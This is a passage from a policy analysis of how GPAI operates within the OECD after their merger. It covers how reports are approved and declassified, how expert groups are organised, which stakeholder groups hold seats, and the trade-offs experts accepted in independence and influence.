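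The OECD's page on AIGO is less helpful because it seems to predate the merger. The page is undated, but it describes GPAI as an outside initiative with representatives in the OECD's expert network. The network's terms of reference list AIGO and GPAI meetings separately, but they may also describe the earlier arrangement.

The division of work between AIGO and the Plenary is equally unclear. Formally, AIGO directs the DPC's programme on AI, the Plenary directs GPAI's programme, and the OECD's core AI budget is the main source of funding for GPAI's Secretariat. The concept note mentions AIGO's chair, bureau and Participants but has no rule for which projects belong to which body. Many OECD governments may send the same officials to both bodies, which would make coordination easier for them than for countries outside the OECD.

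This gap could weaken equal footing. If India blocked a report in the Plenary, OECD members might take the topic to the DPC and publish the work without the GPAI name. Nothing public indicates that they have done this, but they could do so as long as the DPC can approve AI papers by itself. The OECD's publications show that its committees still approve such papers on their own.

OECD papers usually carry a note identifying the body that approved and declassified them (released them for publication). According to one note, the DPC and the OECD's industry committee declassified a paper on chips on 20 November 2025, the week after GPAI's Plenary met in Paris (OECD, 2025). The OECD's public governance committee declassified *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 200 uses of AI in government, on 5 September 2025. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy,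 gives that date in its notice *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*.

These examples show that GPAI did not take over all of the OECD's AI work, but not that the committees are bypassing it. Chips fall under industrial policy, and public administration officials have an obvious interest in how governments use AI. It is also impossible to tell from two papers how many others the Plenary has declassified under its own powers.

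A third publication, the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), is closer to GPAI's work. Published on 15 September, it draws on interviews with organisations that develop or use AI agents. Agentic AI was among the projects the Secretariat had proposed to GPAI's Plenary ten months earlier, and the OECD's website lists the partnership as a keyword for the paper. The paper therefore probably came out of GPAI's programme, although it appeared in the OECD's own series of AI papers, with the OECD as its author. The keyword does not establish who approved the paper, so a reader needs to check the approval note. Every GPAI member has the chance to block a paper that the Plenary declassifies, but countries outside the OECD normally have no such chance when the DPC declassifies it.

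## What influence do experts and stakeholder groups have?

Experts and stakeholder groups can propose projects, comment on drafts and speak to governments directly, but they have no vote on what GPAI publishes. OECD staff write the reports, and any member government can block one. Experts who want more freedom can run projects under a separate label, without money from the partnership.

### One community from two networks

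Under GPAI's concept note, the old Multistakeholder Expert Group and the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) merged into the single expert community, bringing their working groups with them. ONE AI was an informal network that first met in early 2020.

The OECD reports over 500 experts, but its *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* gives a lower figure of "240+". That page also still gives the number of member countries as 44, so the lower figure is probably out of date.

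Member governments nominate experts. The Secretariat may invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, regions, stakeholder groups and gender. Nominations are open all year, and the founders did not envisage a limit on how long an expert can take part.

Under GPAI's 2022 terms, experts served for three years at a time and could nominate themselves. The Executive Council and the Steering Committee had to balance self-nominated experts against the governments' nominees. The concept note doesn't mention self-nomination. A researcher whose government is uninterested in them, or annoyed with them, now seems to depend on an invitation from the Secretariat.

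Under the OECD's terms of reference for ONE AI, an expert's status lasts one year. The Secretariat and the group's co-chairs decide whether to renew it after considering attendance and the expertise they need. An expert can be renewed indefinitely, but renewal is not guaranteed. It is unclear whether these terms now cover the whole community or only the groups that came from the OECD.

No official list of the current working groups seems to be public. The closest substitute is the menu of the OECD's AI website, which in November 2026 listed themes, not all of which necessarily have an expert group:

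| Origin | Groups in June 2024 | On the website in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Responsible AI; data governance; future of work; innovation and commercialisation | All four |
| ONE AI | Risk and accountability; data and privacy; incidents; AI futures; compute and climate; AI index | The first five (compute and climate as "AI Compute"); the index appears as a tool |
| Not among the ten groups | | Generative AI; AI in government; AI and health; work, innovation, productivity and skills |

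The Secretariat was supposed to look for gaps and duplication among the ten groups, in consultation with the Steering Group. There is little sign that it did on the website, which still lists a group on data governance alongside one on data and privacy, and a group on responsible AI alongside one on risk and accountability.

Some of the old GPAI groups may be inactive. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* page still lists projects from 2024 as current. The website could be out of date, but this evidence suggests that the merger gave the experts a common membership and common access to governments without doing much to combine their groups.

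### Who gets a seat

Besides the working groups' co-chairs and the three Expert Support Centres, four stakeholder groups have seats in the Steering Group and may speak in the Plenary as observers: business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community (the engineers and organisations that maintain the internet and its standards).

The concept note refers to the stakeholder groups only by category. Four organisations represent them in the OECD's digital policy work:

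- Business at OECD (BIAC);
- the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC);
- the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC);
- the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC).

The business, union and technical community groups (BIAC, TUAC and ITAC) were on GPAI's list of delegations for the December 2024 ministers' meeting in Belgrade. The civil society group, CSISAC, was not, and the record gives no reason. This one absence is only weak evidence that civil society has less influence. The OECD still lists civil society in the Steering Group, but not the unions or the technical community.

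The partnership also sometimes hears from organisations without a seat. The Project Liberty Institute (2026) reported that the OECD and GPAI had invited it to present its work on responsible AI investing on 11 June 2026, the last day of that month's Plenary.

Before the merger, experts had six of the twelve votes on GPAI's Steering Committee, which compiled the annual work plan. Proposals needed a two-thirds majority, so five experts could block one if all twelve members took part. Governments made the final decisions in the Executive Council, which experts attended only by invitation. The merger gave experts a standing place at the meetings where governments decide, but they lost their votes in the committee that prepared the decisions.

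### How a report gets written

A GPAI report has to fit the work programme that the Plenary has endorsed. The concept note then sets out six steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on it, after any revision.
4. The Secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary comments on the text, or approves and declassifies it.
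6. The report appears on a GPAI web page run by the Secretariat, with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Any member can stop a report by keeping the project out of the work programme or by objecting to publication. Members have no formal veto during the rounds of comment in between. But a government that dislikes a passage can make clear that it will object to publication, which gives the Secretariat a good reason to change the passage early.

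Members have less control over other kinds of output. The Secretariat only has to inform the Steering Group and the Plenary of a workshop and send the Plenary a summary afterwards. Before a new database goes online, the Secretariat shares the plans with the Plenary for comment, but the note doesn't require formal approval.

The Secretariat influences the work mainly by writing the text. It proposes the structure, identifies the relevant experts and decides how to reconcile their comments. Under the ONE AI terms, it also selects the expert groups' co-chairs after consulting member countries and experts, whereas GPAI's old working groups elected their own co-chairs.

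The same terms require the Secretariat's drafts to reflect the experts' deliberations accurately. Experts can complain if a draft doesn't, and their co-chairs can do so in front of governments. But the experts are unpaid, normally cover their own travel, and meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, which puts them at a disadvantage against full-time staff who know the subject and have written the draft.

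A report can go ahead even if experts disagree. The co-chairs aim for full consensus but can accept "rough consensus", meaning that a majority agrees. If the experts don't reach even that, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, as long as it describes the disagreement neutrally. Governments in the Plenary have no equivalent of rough consensus.

### An early look at agentic AI

The OECD's (2025) summary of a meeting of the Expert Group on AI Futures is a rare record of project ideas at an early stage. The group's three co-chairs were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. At the meeting, held on 14 November 2024 immediately after the first Plenary, Yuko Harayama, head of the Tokyo Expert Support Centre, presented three project ideas for 2025: agentic AI, "red lines" that AI should not cross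 in high-risk industries, and ways to design AI systems to be safe from the start. GPAI's members were reviewing the same ideas in parallel.

The experts agreed that agentic AI was relevant but wanted a clear definition and scope. One suggested updating the OECD's existing scheme for classifying AI systems instead of creating a new one. Another warned that red lines could also restrict useful applications. Participants also asked for a way to show expert disagreement in publications, and one proposed reporting the spread of opinions instead of seeking consensus. Reporting the spread would be more informative, but a government might then object to an opinion just because it appeared under the GPAI name.

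Fifteen months later, the statement from the ministers' meeting in New Delhi listed continued analysis of agentic AI as a priority and linked to a published OECD report on it. The list of GPAI priorities did not mention red lines or safety by design. Governments may have rejected those ideas, or the work may have continued under another heading. The experts were consulted while the projects could still be changed, but the public documents don't show how much of their advice was adopted.

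### Projects outside the work programme

Experts can also work on projects outside this process, without funding from the partnership's budget. The concept note provides for an affiliated brand with its own logo, so that readers can distinguish these projects from work the Plenary has approved. The experts inform members of a proposal through the Secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment on it and on the use of the brand.

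The note doesn't explain what happens if a member's comment is negative. On a literal reading, the member can object but not veto. The Centres still have reason to take objections seriously, because they want governments to use their work. Under the old GPAI, by contrast, a single member could stop an Expert Support Centre from entering a collaboration that brought significant outside money or support to a project.

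The main users of this route are the three Centres: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo. Their own governments fund them. The OECD now calls them Centres of the GPAI Expert Community and their work "GPAI Associated Projects". In 2026 they are supporting nine of these projects, including mentoring for teams that deploy responsible AI, a roadmap for sharing government data, and a network of laboratories that study AI at work.

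Some of the ideas come from the Centres' innovation workshops. Over 170 people attended the one NICT hosted in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May 2025, according to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025). They worked in small groups on AI in the Global South, open-source AI, compatibility between national rules, and multilingual AI. Two of the nine projects for 2026 build on this workshop. One will develop datasets and models that reflect more languages and cultures, and the other will develop an online platform for collecting and testing good practices.

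Ideas from workshops held outside the work programme can later be considered for inclusion in it. The 2026 workshop, held in Rio de Janeiro on 19 and 20 May, was the first in the series to take place outside the Centres' home cities. Participants discussed AI literacy, cooperation on governance, local knowledge and cultural diversity. Task forces were then to develop their proposals into concept notes for possible inclusion in GPAI's 2027 work plan. According to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026), the Plenary would discuss the selected projects in December 2026.

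This arrangement favours the three countries that fund a Centre. Other members may designate national AI institutes to join the expert community, but those institutes have no guaranteed seat in the Steering Group. The founders had no plans for more Centres but left the possibility open. Canada and France thus keep some of the influence that Wyckoff says other members had resented, and Japan shares it. This influence is smaller than before the merger because the Secretariat now coordinates the working groups that the Centres used to support.

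### What the experts gave up

Before the integrated partnership, GPAI's experts had freedom to publish, within limits. Governments chose the projects and could comment on drafts, but the finished reports were the "sole responsibility" of the experts, and only the experts leading the project had to approve them. The reports included a disclaimer about whose views they represented.

The OECD still hosts these reports in an archive. A notice in the OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* states that they were "not subject to approval by GPAI and OECD members". They include 2022 guidelines on intellectual property and the scraping of publicly accessible data. Scraping is contentious because AI developers collect much of their training material this way.

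Today, a similar report would need the consent of 46 countries and the EU to appear under the GPAI name. That probably encourages cautious wording and uncontroversial topics, although no government is publicly known to have blocked an expert report. Such a case might never become public, because the ONE AI terms bar participants from releasing the group's papers or using its discussions for other purposes. An expert whose finding was cut could still publish their own research, but not the group's draft.

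In return, experts get governments' attention before policy is settled, and their work can appear with governments' approval. If Wyckoff is right that GPAI produced few useful outputs, experts' earlier freedom brought them little influence. The new arrangement is worse for experts who want to criticise governments, though probably better for those who want to shape what governments do together. The affiliated brand only partly makes up for the lost freedom, because its projects need other funding and lack the Plenary's approval.
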